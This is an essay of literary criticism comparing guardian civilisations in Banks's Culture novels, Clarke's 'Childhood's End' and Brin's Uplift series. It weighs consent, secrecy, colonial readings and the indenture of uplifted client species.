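The war has killed the wife of a Chelgrian officer, Quilan, and a priest recruits him to take revenge on the Culture by destroying the Mind that runs its Masaq' Orbital. The Mind learns of the plot from a spy and survives the attack. It suspects that a group of warlike Culture Minds may have helped the plotters, to stop the Culture from growing complacent. The Culture then sends an artificial assassin to kill one of the Chelgrians responsible. Jacobs points out that the killing is horribly cruel even though nobody is there to be deterred by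 it, and he wonders whether the Culture's care for others has become less than benevolent.

The cruelty matters to the case for intervention because that case rests mainly on the Culture's good character. The Culture asks outsiders to accept secrecy, and occasionally war, on the understanding that it acts for their benefit. The assassin's victim had conspired to attack an Orbital, which gave the Culture a motive to kill him but not to torture him.

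### Does the Culture exist to copy itself?

Heath offers an explanation of Contact that doesn't depend on it being good. He starts with the *meme*, Richard Dawkins's term for a piece of culture that spreads from person to person as a gene spreads through a population. Some memes, such as cooking food with fire, spread because they are useful, while others, such as chain letters, spread only because they prompt people to pass them on.

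Heath argues that cultures used to win mostly by supporting effective institutions. Roman culture, for example, spread because it sustained a powerful empire. Now that most countries have converged on markets and bureaucracies, their cultures compete less on usefulness and more on appeal. Banks imagines the limit of this trend, where machines have solved scarcity, crime and defence. A culture then no longer has to be useful to survive, and the one best at spreading will win.

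Heath sees Contact as how the Culture reproduces. Contact makes sure that the "good guys" win on each planet, but the good guys are the people who share the Culture's values. People in the Culture see this as defending justice, while an outsider would see the Culture making more of itself. Heath thinks citizens support Contact because their lives consist entirely of hobbies, which leaves them no other source of meaning. In *Consider Phlebas*, Banks calls Contact's work "secular evangelism". Heath compares the Culture to the Borg, the cyborgs in *Star Trek* who absorb every species they meet, except that the Culture sincerely thinks it is helping.

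His account explains why the Culture fought so stubbornly when the Idirans had expected a pleasure-loving society to give up. Each side believed it had a mission to other peoples, and defeat would have taken away its reason for living. The account also fits a warning in *Use of Weapons*, where the politician Beychae tells Zakalwe that the Culture wants other people to be like itself. Beychae adds that it probably also believes machines should run every civilisation, and that fewer people want that.

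But a way of life that spreads well can also be good for the people who adopt it. Literacy spreads partly because parents who can read teach their children, and people don't value it less for that. A commenter on Heath's essay objects that nearly every society tries to reproduce itself, so the comparison with the Borg would apply to all of them. Heath also claims that the Culture has no purpose beyond reproducing itself, which is hard to reconcile with what Contact does. A civilisation that existed only to copy itself would welcome immigrants and would be unlikely to pass over Earth, as the Culture did.

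Banks's denial that Contact makes miniature Cultures is not conclusive either, because somebody has to decide what counts as a society's "own potential". In *Matter* (2008), the Culture helps to install a new political leader in a roughly medieval society, and Jacobs thinks there is no real question about what that society will become. A harder test would be a society that flourishes in a way the Culture dislikes, such as one that has abolished poverty and torture but refuses to treat intelligent machines as persons. Heath says that Contact would work against it. Banks could answer that conscious machines are persons, so this society is still oppressing someone. If he is right about machines, the intervention rescues them, and it is no objection that it also spreads the Culture's values, because a theory of how values spread doesn't establish whether they are correct.

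### Can a good record replace consent?

One argument for intervening without permission is that doing nothing is also a choice. If the Culture can stop torture in Azad and declines to, it bears some responsibility for the torture that follows. Another argument, which philosophers call *hypothetical consent*, appeals to what people would agree to in advance. Someone who did not know which planet she would be born on, but knew that Contact improved life on most of the planets where it intervened, might well prefer a galaxy with Contact in it.

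However, Contact chose the Chelgrians knowing that they were descended from predators and divided into strict castes. The success rate across all societies is little guide to the danger of setting such a people against one another. A good average also doesn't compensate the people an intervention harms. If one intervention saves ten billion lives and another, on a different planet, kills two billion people, the total is excellent, but the two billion have died for a policy that did them no good and that they had no chance to reject.

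The name Special Circumstances makes the statistics even harder to rely on. Heath explains that it marks each operation as an exception that sets no precedent. In *Use of Weapons*, Sma tells Zakalwe that her section works where the ordinary rules of right and wrong break down. A record of success is useful only if the next case resembles the earlier ones, so an agency that treats every case as exceptional can't rely very heavily on its average results. Sma seems to recognise the problem. "We think we're right; we even think we can prove it," she says, but adds that they can never be sure.

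Proof that the Culture was right to act may also come too late to guide anyone. The Idiran War caused 851.4 billion casualties, according to the figures Heath quotes. Binder describes how millions of Culture citizens protested by going into hibernation until the Culture could show statistically that the war had been justified. This took hundreds of years, because the suffering the war had supposedly prevented had to exceed the suffering it had caused. The Culture agent Balveda was one of the hibernating citizens. She woke once the war had been judged justified, and chose to die a few months later.

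Even that verdict came from the winning side. The Culture selects the societies, carries out the interventions, and decides what counts as an improvement and when to stop measuring it. Its Minds may be scrupulously honest, but few patients would be satisfied with a hospital that assessed its own operations this way. An independent check would need someone outside the Culture with access to its failures, including the secret ones.

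Intervention without consent can still be justified in some cases. A passer-by may pull an unconscious driver from a burning car, because the driver would almost certainly consent and would die if the passer-by waited for permission. The victims of Azad's torturers are in a similar position, since they can't safely ask for help but would presumably want it. A good record of past interventions matters here because it gives some assurance that the rescuer can help without causing further harm.

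The lower-caste Chelgrians were oppressed, but they could still have decided whether they wanted the Culture's help. Many might have welcomed it, and some might have accepted the risk of a civil war to be free of the castes. Asking them would have been difficult, since their rulers would probably have found out and cracked down. But Contact could at least have told the leaders of the anti-caste movement who was backing them and what might go wrong. Instead, the Chelgrians learned of the Culture's part in the war only after billions of them had died.

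## Clarke's Overlords and their undisclosed purpose

The humans of *Childhood's End*, like the Chelgrians, learn what their guardians were doing only when it is too late to object. Karellen waits about a century before he tells them why he came. During that century, what people know and what they can still refuse change several times.

### Arrival and indirect rule

When the Overlords' ships appear, two rocket engineers who once worked for Nazi Germany are preparing rival launches. Konrad Schneider, who leads the Soviet programme, feels despair for the first time in his life. His American counterpart, Reinhold Hoffman, has given thirty years to the work but feels no regret. The Overlords have made a trip to the Moon seem pointless simply by arriving from another star, without touching either rocket.

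One major power tries to resist the Overlords with a nuclear missile, but it has no effect, and Karellen doesn't bother to retaliate. In *The Overlord's Burden*, a study of the novel as a story about the British Empire, Candelaria notes that Karellen addresses the whole planet in perfect English and then governs by *indirect rule*, a British method in which a foreign power gives its orders through local institutions. Karellen gives his through the United Nations. The Soviet delegate correctly objects that the UN Charter doesn't allow this, but his objection changes nothing.

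The Overlords let national governments run their own affairs as long as they aren't cruel. In South Africa, where a new government has taken away the white minority's civil rights, Karellen blots out the sun over Cape Town for half an hour, and the government gives in the next day. When a bullfighter wounds a bull, the Overlords make everyone in the arena feel its pain. To Karellen's credit, nobody dies in either case, but people learn from both incidents that resistance is hopeless.

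The main opposition to the Overlords is the Freedom League. Its leader, Alexander Wainwright, doesn't necessarily mind a united world, but he thinks humans must create it themselves. He admits that the Overlords have brought security, peace and prosperity, but complains that they have taken liberty in return. Other opponents kidnap Rikki Stormgren, the Finnish Secretary-General. They can't answer when he challenges them to name one act of the Overlords that hasn't proved beneficial in the end.

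Stormgren's challenge tests only what the Overlords have done so far, though it sounds unanswerable. A farmer who feeds and shelters his lambs and calls the vet when they are ill could pass the same test for months before sending them to slaughter. To judge the whole arrangement, the kidnappers would need to know its purpose, which nobody on Earth knows.

### Fifty years behind a screen

Stormgren meets Karellen regularly aboard his ship, but a screen hides the Overlord from him. Karellen promises that his people will show themselves in fifty years. Stormgren smuggles a device on board to see past the screen and apparently catches a glimpse, becoming the first human to learn part of the truth. He later helps to hide it by telling a reporter that the device failed, because he has come to agree that humanity isn't ready. He believes that Karellen let him look out of affection, though he wonders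 whether it is that "of a man for a devoted and intelligent dog".

Candelaria argues that Clarke arranges the plot to prove Karellen right. Even after half a century of good government, almost everyone feels an instant of ancient terror at the sight of the Overlords' horns and wings, so an earlier appearance might have caused mass hysteria. The wait also suits the Overlords because few people will be left who remember living without supervision. This supports one man's protest that after fifty years Earth's independence and heritage will be dead.

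Shortly before Karellen shows himself, all the great ships except his own vanish, and people discover that the missing ships were illusions. *From Utopian Visions to Dystopian Revelations in Arthur C. Clarke's Childhood's End* (Çakır and Karaduman, 2025) compares the false fleet to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching and so behave as if one always is. The comparison suits the ships well but daily life less well, since Clarke writes that most people seldom thought about the Overlords at all.

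The Overlords' devilish appearance is explained only at the end of the novel, when the Overlord Rashaverak says that the image of the devil was a premonition, a memory of humanity's end that had somehow travelled backwards in time. People had assumed that the Overlords visited Earth in prehistory and left a bad memory behind, but they had never visited.

That makes the fifty-year wait look worse. The fear was an accurate warning, and almost the only one people had. Karellen treated it as a superstition they needed to outgrow before they could meet him calmly, and by waiting for it to fade, he removed the warning.

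### The golden age and its boredom

By the time the Overlords show themselves, robot factories produce all the ordinary necessities of life almost free. Education lasts so long that Jan Rodricks, who is 27, still has several years of college ahead of him. A reliable contraceptive and an infallible paternity test have ended the old sexual rules. Clarke writes that by the standard of all earlier ages "it was Utopia".

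Clarke also describes what humanity has lost. Original research has dwindled, for the reason given earlier, and nobody has produced an outstanding new work of literature, music, painting or sculpture for generations. He blames the decline in art on the end of strife, but this is less convincing than his account of science. A physicist may well lose heart if the Overlords have already solved her problem, but the Overlords haven't written the novels that humans might write, and comfortable people in peaceful countries have produced plenty of good art.

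It is also unclear how much of the boredom is the guardians' fault. Huntington (1974), in *The Unity of Childhood's End*, compares the golden age with Diaspar, the perfect city of Clarke's later novel *The City and the Stars* (1956). Diaspar has no alien rulers, and its central computer obstructs nobody and even helps the hero explore. Yet its people have lost their curiosity because the city meets every need that once made them curious. If Huntington is right, Clarke thought that successful technology could cause stagnation without any guardian.

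Humans under the Overlords have to assume that they are rediscovering things, whereas the inhabitants of Diaspar could in principle discover something new to everyone. Humans under the Overlords also have nowhere to go. Clarke writes that along with war, hunger and disease the Overlords had "also abolished adventure", a line that *Clarke's Utopian Vision* treats as a possible sign of his own difficulty with utopias.

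At this stage people could probably refuse a good deal if they saw any reason to. They can choose whether to work and, more or less, where to live. But they think the golden age is permanent, or the start of something better, when it is a waiting period whose end the Overlords already expect.

### The ban on the stars

The Overlords stop humans from travelling beyond the Moon. Jan, who wants to see other worlds, stows away on a ship bound for the Overlords' home planet. When the news gets out, Karellen holds a press conference to explain the ban. He says a human among the stars would be like a caveman in a modern city, where things he doesn't understand might kill him. Karellen adds that part of his duty has been to protect humans from forces out there that they can't imagine. He ends with the words "The planets you may one day possess. But the stars are not for man."

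The remark about the stars is arguably true, if the beings that eventually leave Earth are no longer human. The remark about the planets is harder to defend. Karellen later says that the Overmind sent him when it knew that humanity was ready for its transformation, so he had every reason to expect that no future generation of humans would settle Mars or anywhere else. He did more than withhold a plan, because he answered a question about humanity's future in a way that gave people false hope.

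The ship travels close to the speed of light, so Jan ages only a few months on the round trip while about eighty years pass on Earth. He sees a city built for flying creatures and a museum of objects taken from many worlds. He also sees something like a living volcano, the closest anyone comes to seeing the Overmind. Before stowing away, he had written in a farewell letter to his sister that without the Overlords humans might already have reached Mars and Venus. He admitted that they might equally well have destroyed themselves with cobalt bombs, but he sometimes wished they had had the chance to stand on their own feet.

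### New Athens

Some people notice that the golden age is stagnant, and they set up an island colony called New Athens to keep human art and independence alive. One of its managers complains that people elsewhere have become "passive sponges". The colony screens applicants with psychological tests, and residents may leave if they dislike living there. George and Jean Greggson move there with their children. Jean worries about having to cook, after a lifetime of dialling a central kitchen and waiting five minutes for dinner. Huntington thinks Clarke is laughing both at a future in which people are too pampered to cook and at sophisticated people who play at the simple life.

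The colony of New Athens is the most serious human refusal under the Overlords, who don't interfere with it because they have no need to. An Overlord who inspects it concludes that it is an interesting experiment that can't affect the future. Samuelson points out that the colony even helps the Overlords, because it gathers many of the most gifted children in one place, where they can watch the children change.

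The Overlords' tolerance of dissent is poor evidence that they respected the colonists, though such tolerance is usually a good sign in a guardian. The colonists were free to oppose everything except the plan that mattered, because they had never heard of it.

### The last generation

Stanford Law School estimates that the change in the children begins at least fifteen years after the Overlords show themselves, and probably about forty. The Greggsons' son dreams of alien planets. Other children under ten soon have similar dreams and start moving objects with their minds. Karellen compares the spread of the change to crystals forming around the first nucleus in a saturated solution. Parents watch their children's personalities dissolve from hour to hour.

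Karellen tells humanity about the Overmind only at this point. He announces that the Overlords will take the changed children to a continent of their own. People now know roughly what is happening, but they can decide only how to spend the rest of their lives. Most of the people of New Athens stay on their island and blow it up. The others grow old in a world where no more children are born.

Jan returns to find himself the last man alive. About three hundred million children remain, naked and filthy, with faces "emptier than the faces of the dead". They move together in a dance that the Overlords have analysed endlessly without finding any meaning. In a single moment the children wipe out the plants and animals around them, perhaps because other minds disturbed them. When they start to interfere with the planet's rotation, the Overlords decide it is no longer safe to stay. They offer Jan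 a place on their ship, but he chooses to remain and describe the end to them as the children consume the Earth and depart.

### Guardians who cannot follow

The central twist is that the Overlords, who seemed to be the highest beings, rank below the Overmind and cannot join it. Their minds may be a hundred times as powerful as human ones, but they lack the necessary psychic abilities. Huntington expresses the novel's structure as an equation in which humans are to the Overlords as the Overlords are to the Overmind. The equation fails in the final part, when the humans' children bypass the Overlords' level and join the Overmind while the Overlords stay where they were.

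One of the Overlords says that they have acted as midwives at a difficult birth. They have done the same for other species, always on the Overmind's orders, and they study each transformation hoping to understand what they themselves lack. Karellen reflects that his people must serve but will not lose their souls in doing so. This makes him more sympathetic and also gives him a private interest in the result that he didn't mention at the start.

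"Midwife" is too kind a word for the Overlords. A midwife works for a woman who knows she is pregnant, but humanity didn't know that anything was about to be born, let alone that humanity itself would not survive the birth.

Most stories about guardians make it clear who is being guarded, but in *Childhood's End* the children and the adults fare so differently that they need to be considered separately. The children far surpass the Overlords. The adults are no cleverer at the end than at the beginning, and Karellen tells them the truth only after they have lost their children. When he explains why he must isolate the children, he says that his duty is to protect "those I have been sent here to guard", by which he means protecting them from the adults. By his own account, then, the adults who thought the Overlords were looking after them were mostly part of the children's surroundings.

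### Raised or replaced?

A change counts as uplift only if the same being still exists afterwards. Someone who knocks down a cottage and builds a hospital on the site hasn't improved the cottage, even if the hospital is much more useful and reuses some of the old bricks.

Something of humanity survives in the children, who have human parents and, until the end, human bodies. Their powers were always latent in the species. In a passage that Çakır and Karaduman quote, the new being has absorbed everything the human race ever achieved, and Clarke calls this "not tragedy, but fulfilment".

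But preserving people's achievements doesn't allow the people themselves to continue. A library can preserve every issue of a closed newspaper, but nobody is left to write the next one. A child who joins the Overmind stops caring about his parents, his dog and his own name, and no later stage of the process gives him more of anything he wanted.

Ordinary growing up also replaces many of a child's wants, yet few adults think that the child they used to be has died. Huntington takes Clarke's model to be St Paul, who put away childish things when he became a man. However, an adult remembers living through her childhood and usually still cares about some of the same people. She also changes slowly enough to have a say in what she becomes. The children in the novel show no sign of any of this.

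The evidence is one-sided. As Candelaria notes, Clarke always shows the transformed children from the outside, through Jan or the Overlords, none of whom can read their minds. The children's blank faces are therefore weak evidence that their minds are blank, and the new being could remember its human childhood in detail. But it kills the living things around it without apparent feeling and uses up the planet its parents lived on, which suggests that whatever it remembers about human life no longer matters to it.

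On balance, the children look more like a replacement for humanity than like uplifted humans. The replacement may be magnificent, and a reader who cares mainly about how much intelligence or awareness the universe contains might welcome it. But nobody in the story, child or adult, gets a better human life from it. Çakır and Karaduman cite the critic Elana Gomel, who calls the ending a negation of human history, and she seems right on this narrower question.

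### Karellen's defence

Karellen justifies the Overlords' actions most fully in his final speech, as shown in Shmoop's *chapter 20 summary* and Candelaria's quotations from the novel. He says that stories about telepathy, precognition and poltergeists had some basis in real powers. By the twentieth century, humans were close to awakening these powers without understanding them, and were approaching an "abyss" they didn't know was there. Few species cross it unaided, so the Overmind sent the Overlords to stop the research, prevent a nuclear war and keep humanity safe until the change could take place properly.

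He adds that uncontrolled human powers could have threatened the rest of the galaxy as well as Earth. The study guide LitCharts compares this to letting a child play with a firearm. If he is right, humans had no right to be left entirely alone, just as owning a flat doesn't give a man the right to store explosives in a building he shares with others.

Even if a reader accepts all of this, the secrecy needs a separate defence. Karellen offers part of one when he says that the parents might have killed the children. Announcing that psychic powers exist might also have encouraged people to look for them. And if the transformation was inevitable, the truth might only have replaced a century of peace with dread. When the novel appeared, doctors often hid fatal diagnoses from patients for a similar reason.

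Most doctors now think that practice was wrong, mainly because patients had things they wanted to do with the time they had left. The adults in the novel did too. Some would have decided not to have children, others would have spent far more time with the ones they had, and some might have insisted on seeing Mars. Karellen took these decisions away from people who were in no pain and had decades to live.

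The argument about research also justifies less of the secrecy than he needs it to. A government can publicly ban work on a dangerous virus without publishing instructions for making one. The Overlords could likewise have announced that certain experiments were dangerous and that they intended to stop them. It is hard to see how their silence about the last generation made those experiments safer. The silence did prevent resistance. Parents will fight to keep their children, which is a reason to hide a plan from them whether or not the plan is good.

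Nobody can check the story. The Overlords have no psychic powers themselves, so even they must take the danger partly on trust from the Overmind. Samuelson points out that Karellen contradicts himself within two paragraphs, first saying that human science could never have dealt with psychic powers and then that he came to stop research into them that was succeeding. Karellen has already given different accounts of his mission by then, and Samuelson warns that even the last may not be true.

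The danger, if it was real, could excuse the Overlords for taking control, and perhaps for concealing details of the powers, but not for letting people plan for a future that the Overlords knew would never come.

### Utopia, colony or fulfilment

Critics disagree about how Clarke wanted readers to judge the Overlords' Earth. Mark Hillegas described it as a real utopia, but Samuelson later argued against him, calling the novel "a critique of utopian goals". The middle chapters contain good evidence for Samuelson's view. People who have everything they need grow anxious, resentful and listless, and even the artists of New Athens doubt that their work has any real value. The Overlords, who are long-lived, orderly and rational, envy the species that can leave such an existence behind.

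Çakır and Karaduman go further and argue that every utopia contains the seeds of its own destruction. The plot doesn't really support them. The golden age is dull, but both it and New Athens end because the Overmind takes the children, before either society can fail by itself.

Candelaria and Cox-Strong, in *Utopian Wasteland*, both read the Overlords as colonial rulers, and this reading has the most direct support in the text. Clarke compares educated humans under the Overlords to a cultured Indian under the British Raj, who can see the peace and prosperity but wonders what people will have to give up for them. Candelaria thinks that Clarke, writing soon after India's independence, made the Overlords into the noble administrators the British would have liked to be, and steered readers into sympathising with them. Cox-Strong focuses instead on what the Overlords were preparing. He calls the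 golden age a "holding pen" and argues that a society can't be a utopia if someone has already decided that it has no future.

Cox-Strong supports this with a comparison to Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, in which humans discover that a hostile alien fleet will reach Earth in about four hundred years. Because they know about the danger, they can prepare and hope, while the people of Clarke's golden age are safe and comfortable but can do neither. The comparison shows what secrecy takes away, but candour may not have given Clarke's humans the same kind of hope. Liu's humans believe that they might win, and nothing in *Childhood's End* suggests that anyone could have stopped the Overmind.

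Cox-Strong also claims that the Overlords are never benevolent, which seems too strong. They ended war and hunger for several generations, and Karellen is evidently fond of Stormgren. But colonial officials were also sometimes fond of the people they ruled. Neither critic dwells on the most disturbing parallel, which is that governments in Canada and Australia took Indigenous children from their families to turn them into a different sort of person, and officials said it was for the children's good.

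Other readers see the ending as a triumph, or at least a sacrifice worth making. C. S. Lewis praised Clarke for understanding that some things may have a higher claim on humanity than its own survival. *Childhood's End: Human Nature and Utopia*, a post on a New York University course site, quotes his comment from the book's back cover. Huntington makes the most careful case, arguing that the Overmind is both utterly alien and an expression of qualities that humans already had, so the destruction of the Earth continues the human spirit as well as ending it. He concedes that this isn't logical, because humans can't be the Overmind's equals if they are far below the Overlords, who are themselves far below the Overmind. But he thinks the contradiction works as art.

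Çakır and Karaduman attribute the passage containing the word "fulfilment" to the watching Overlords, who are hardly neutral, since they have longed for such a transformation themselves. The title also implies that something is growing up, but Clarke used the same image elsewhere for a quite different event. Scraps from the Loft's *Immortal Man and Mortal Overlord* quotes a passage in which he dates the end of humanity's childhood to the first landings on Mars and Venus. There, humans grow up by travelling to other planets in ships they have built, and they remain human.

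## How species are raised in Brin's Uplift novels

Karellen hides his purpose from humanity for about a century. Brin's patrons have much less to hide, because everyone in their civilisation knows that a client must serve its patrons under a long indenture in return for uplift.

### From animal to patron

A patron first has to find an animal with what Brin's characters call "Potential". Galactic law protects the places where such animals might evolve. The Institutes are bureaucracies that recruit from every species and are supposed to stay neutral. They decide which planets species may settle and keep others empty, in one case for a million years. The law also restricts who may uplift what. In *The Uplift War*, human and chimpanzee scientists break this law by secretly starting work on gorillas, according to EBSCO's *The Uplift Sequence by David Brin*.

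Next, over many generations, the patron alters the animals' genes and chooses which of them will breed. According to EBSCO, each generation of chimpanzees and dolphins in the human programme is better than the last at speaking, using tools and dealing with humans. The humans began with chimpanzees, which they took from their families and raised in human surroundings.

Uplift has formal stages. Before a client moves up, outsiders judge its performance on mental and physical tests at a ceremony. The client can also name the patron it wants for the next stage and a *consort*, another species that watches for mistakes and abuse. Neo-chimpanzees and neo-dolphins are both at the second stage.

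Meanwhile the client serves its patron. In *The Uplift War*, Brin puts the usual term of service at "a thousand centuries or more". The Kwackoo, clients of the birdlike Gubru, preen officials, open doors and help to crew warships. A client may settle planets without supervision and look for clients of its own only after its indenture ends. The relationship between patron and client softens over millennia, according to SF Encyclopedia.

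In Brin's novels, a client species serves for a hundred thousand years, about a third of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed. If a generation lasts twenty years, that is five thousand generations. The species is promised parity when its service ends, but almost nobody born into service will live to see it.

### What a patron gains

Patrons gain labour from the species they uplift, but the standing they gain may matter more. A description of the omnibus edition *Earthclan* on the book site BookWyrm calls the clients' indenture a "modest payment for a priceless boon" and says that a clan's honour depends on the number and quality of its clients. According to Fandom's fan-compiled *List of species*, a species' formal name includes all its surviving patrons and clients, so humans are formally Human-ul-Chimpanzee-ul-Dolphin.

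A patron whose clients turn out badly therefore loses face, much as a university does if its graduates can't do their jobs. In a comment on Brown's *Dolphins and Chimps and Aliens, Oh My!* (2017), a retrospective on *Startide Rising*, one reader similarly compared patron and client to a supervisor and a doctoral student. Another replied that in Brin's books the training starts before kindergarten. It actually starts before birth, and patrons, unlike supervisors, can choose their clients' temperament.

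Rank also passes down from patron to client. At a farewell ceremony in *The Uplift War*, an alien diplomat bows less deeply to the human leader than to another ambassador, because humans are a lowly patron species. Fiben Bolger, a neo-chimpanzee in the honour guard, reflects that he, as a client of humans, ranks lower still. His uniform itches badly, but he stands up straight because even a neo-chimpanzee's posture could embarrass the whole clan.

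A patron that cares about its reputation has good reason to make its clients capable, but less reason to make them happy or free. Its reputation depends on other patrons, many of whom admire deference. They might consider a client species a failure if it said what it thought at a ceremony, however much its members enjoyed their lives.

### Patrons with no patron

Humans were lucky to have uplifted chimpanzees and dolphins before meeting the rest of the galaxy, because this gave humans the rank of patron. Without that rank, an older species would probably have adopted them by force, or the galactic powers might have exterminated them for the damage they had done to Earth. Other species call a species without a patron a *wolfling*, and they had not met one for over fifty million years.

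The older species suspect that humans had a patron who abandoned them, and they despise humans for treating their clients as partners, which is unusually generous by galactic standards. Humans put neo-dolphins in command of a starship no more than two centuries after creating them. Neo-chimpanzees study at university, serve as military pilots and make fun of humans to their faces.

The partnership isn't quite equal, though. On the colony world of Garth, the head of government and the militia's senior officers are human, and humans also control the clients' further uplift.

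### A dolphin crew under pressure

In *Startide Rising*, the starship *Streaker* carries 150 neo-dolphins, seven humans and one neo-chimpanzee. The crew find a vast fleet of derelict ships that may have belonged to the Progenitors. They report this to Earth and are told to hide and wait for orders. Alien fleets soon chase them, and the damaged ship hides in the ocean of the planet Kithrup while its pursuers fight overhead.

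When a warship crashes nearby and causes a huge wave, several of the neo-dolphins panic and revert to instinct. Reversion is a constant risk for newly uplifted species in the series. Under enough stress, a neo-dolphin or neo-chimpanzee may lose the power of speech, which neo-chimpanzees find deeply humiliating. Humans panic too, but nobody treats it as evidence that they were never really people. A neo-dolphin who reverts loses, at least temporarily, the ability her status depends on, in front of the species that gave it to her.

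Ignacio Metz, a human geneticist on board, has illegally mixed other animals' genes into some of the dolphins in the crew, which he helped to breed, and one of them is part orca. Takkata-Jim, the new second-in-command, leads a mutiny, and the mutineers' sabotage leaves Captain Creideiki with brain damage. The loyal crew eventually escape by disguising *Streaker* inside the hull of the crashed warship.

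Brown explains that humans, not wanting to treat their clients as slaves, had pushed the dolphins to think for themselves, but had not anticipated such stress or Metz's experiments. Human crews have also mutinied for centuries, and some of the dissenters on *Streaker* wanted to bargain with one of the alien factions to survive, which wasn't a stupid idea. The mutiny therefore doesn't necessarily show that humans gave the dolphins too much responsibility too soon. A crew that could never disagree with its orders would have been more like the obedient clients that humans were trying not to create.

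Metz's secret genetic changes make the mutiny much harder to judge. If one of his dolphins rebels, the captain can blame its genes, and may be right, instead of asking whether it has a point, as he would have to with a human officer. Secretly changing a client's nature harms it both by giving it impulses it didn't choose and by giving everyone else an excuse to ignore its opinions.

### A licence to have children

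In *The Uplift War*, the Gubru invade Garth to take hostages and force Earth to reveal *Streaker*'s secret. They release a gas that poisons only humans, then make the victims report to prison camps for the antidote. They expect the neo-chimpanzees, or *chims*, to be easy to control without their patrons, but the chims organise much of the resistance, with Fiben and the graduate student Gailet Jones among its leaders. The chims' ability to manage without humans is some of the best evidence in the series that the humans meant what they said about partnership.

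Yet these capable people need permission to have children. The Neo-Chimpanzee Uplift Board issues coloured cards according to how desirable it considers a chim's genes. Fiben's blue card, second only to white, lets him join any group marriage and father children with very little genetic counselling. The programme regards the "probationers" at the bottom as failures and bans them from breeding. *The Uplift War, by David Brin*, a review on the website SFF Chronicles, singles out a scene in which a probationer bitterly remarks that he would have been a great success a few generations earlier.

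He has a point, because the standard rises with every generation. A chim can be cleverer than his grandfather and still fail where his grandfather passed. There will always be someone at the bottom, at least until the humans decide that uplift is finished. The system also affects chims who do well. A pleasant, respectable family has invited Fiben to marry into it, and he can't tell whether they like him or just want his blue card.

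The best argument for breeding controls is the history of Garth. About fifty thousand years earlier, a carnivorous species called the Bururalli settled there soon after their release from indenture. Their patrons, the Nahalli, had uplifted them imperfectly, and the Bururalli reverted to an animal state and wiped out all the planet's larger animals. If badly finished uplift can do this, someone needs to make sure that a client's new abilities are stable before letting it settle a planet unsupervised.

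This justifies checking for dangerous instability, but it doesn't obviously justify banning parenthood for chims who are merely less advanced than their neighbours. A civilisation that can rewrite a species' genes could presumably offer to treat a probationer's embryos and let him raise the children. Brin may have wanted the controls to look excessive. Varga (1987), in a review that shares the title *The Uplift War*, thinks Brin is asking whether any group, even a democratic one, may use "totalitarian means" for an end as great as uplift, and finds his answers sketchy. "Totalitarian" suits a board that decides who may be a father, but it is too strong for the society as a whole, since Fiben can insult his patrons over an open radio channel.

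The policy also harms the humans, because the Gubru find collaborators among the chims with restricted breeding rights. One of these probationers, Irongrip, fights Fiben in single combat for the right to choose the chims' next patron.

Brin regards uplift as a gift that humans might one day offer real animals, but he lets Fiben doubt it. Fiben, sweating in a spacesuit that wasn't made for someone with fur, wonders whether apes "might have been just as happy to stay in the forest". He supposes he would have been dirty and ignorant there, but able to scratch.

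### Who punishes a bad patron?

Brin's guardians, called patrons, have to answer to other guardians. A patron in Brin's civilisation, the Five Galaxies, can lose its clients or its rank if it behaves badly enough. By contrast, the Culture's Minds assess their own interventions, and Clarke's Overlords report only to the Overmind.

At the end of *The Uplift War*, the rules work in a client's favour. The Gubru build an enormously expensive ceremonial site on Garth, hoping to adopt a new species there or to take over the chims' uplift. Instead, the half-uplifted gorillas, who can barely speak, choose the Thennanin, a stern and conservative species at war with Earth, as their patrons, and name humans and chims as consorts. The galaxy's rules oblige everyone to respect this choice. The humans who illegally began the gorillas' uplift don't get to keep them, but the Thennanin become Earth's allies,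 which changes the course of the war.

According to Fandom, the galactic powers exterminated the Bururalli for what they did to Garth. The Nahalli, who had uplifted them badly, received a lighter punishment: they lost their independence and became clients of the Thennanin. The galactic powers may have had no other way to stop the destruction, but if they had put a client's welfare first, they would surely have tried harder to save the Bururalli.

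The enforcers are also patrons, or hope to be. They share an interest in protecting wild planets, which produce future clients, but have much less reason to question indenture, which benefits them all. Even where they want to enforce the rules, their power is uneven. Brown describes a galaxy where might often makes right, and the rules of civilised warfare allow the Gubru to take a whole colony hostage. According to BookWyrm, some clans have exploited or destroyed helpless clients, and others have abandoned them for no apparent reason.

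Outside enforcement is still better than none, because a mistreated client can appeal to someone and its patron has rivals who would gladly expose the patron's crimes. But clients are best protected when their interests happen to match a rival's ambitions.

### An inherited debt

EBSCO describes uplift as both altruistic and "brutally practical", since most of the older species use their new clients as slaves. Brin calls this *indenture*, which sounds milder. Many poor Europeans came to colonial America as indentured servants, working for perhaps four to seven years in return for the voyage. They were often treated harshly, but many had agreed to the bargain, and those who survived could expect years of freedom afterwards.

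A client species owes its patron a debt for uplift, which began before any of its members could consent. Their descendants inherit the debt for thousands of generations. This is closer to hereditary bondage than to a contract, even if the patron is kind. The promise of eventual release makes it better than permanent slavery for the species, but it makes very little difference to a Kwackoo who spends her whole life preening her patrons' feathers.

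### Looking everything up

A released client is supposed to be its patron's equal, but both depend on the Galactic Library, which holds the discoveries of billions of years. Most species consult it instead of doing research, so technology has almost stopped changing. After two weeks of studying its plans, Fiben flies a scout ship older than his own species.

One danger of relying on the Library is that its contents may be wrong or incomplete. Before humans settled Garth, a careful older species surveyed the planet and reported that a network of forest vines moved nutrients between trees. The surveyors missed that the vines also travel slowly in search of new minerals, which humans discovered by looking for themselves. This movement might help save the planet's ecosystem.

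The other danger is that someone may be tampering with the Library's answers, which would leave even a species that has completed its indenture at the mercy of whoever edits them. In *Sundiver*, an alien librarian posted to the Library's branch on Earth joins a scientific expedition to discredit it. In *Startide Rising*, the crew of *Streaker* salvage the Library unit from the wrecked warship to compare it with their own, because Earth suspects that someone has censored the human copy.

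Brin's humans could easily lose heart, as Clarke's scientists did, when faced with so much inherited knowledge, so their government's psychologists encourage contempt for aliens who look things up. Brin explains that the alternative would be a crushing sense of inferiority. The policy seems to work, since humans keep exploring and sometimes find things that everyone else has missed. But it annoys species that might have been friends, and through it the government manages its own people's feelings for their own good.

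### The traeki and the Jophur

The clearest case of a patron rewriting what its client wants involves the *traeki* of the later trilogy. A traeki is a stack of fleshy rings, each with its own function and limited mind. Together the rings make up one thinking being with no single self in charge. Traeki store their memories as layers of wax. They like living in swamps and are extremely peaceful.

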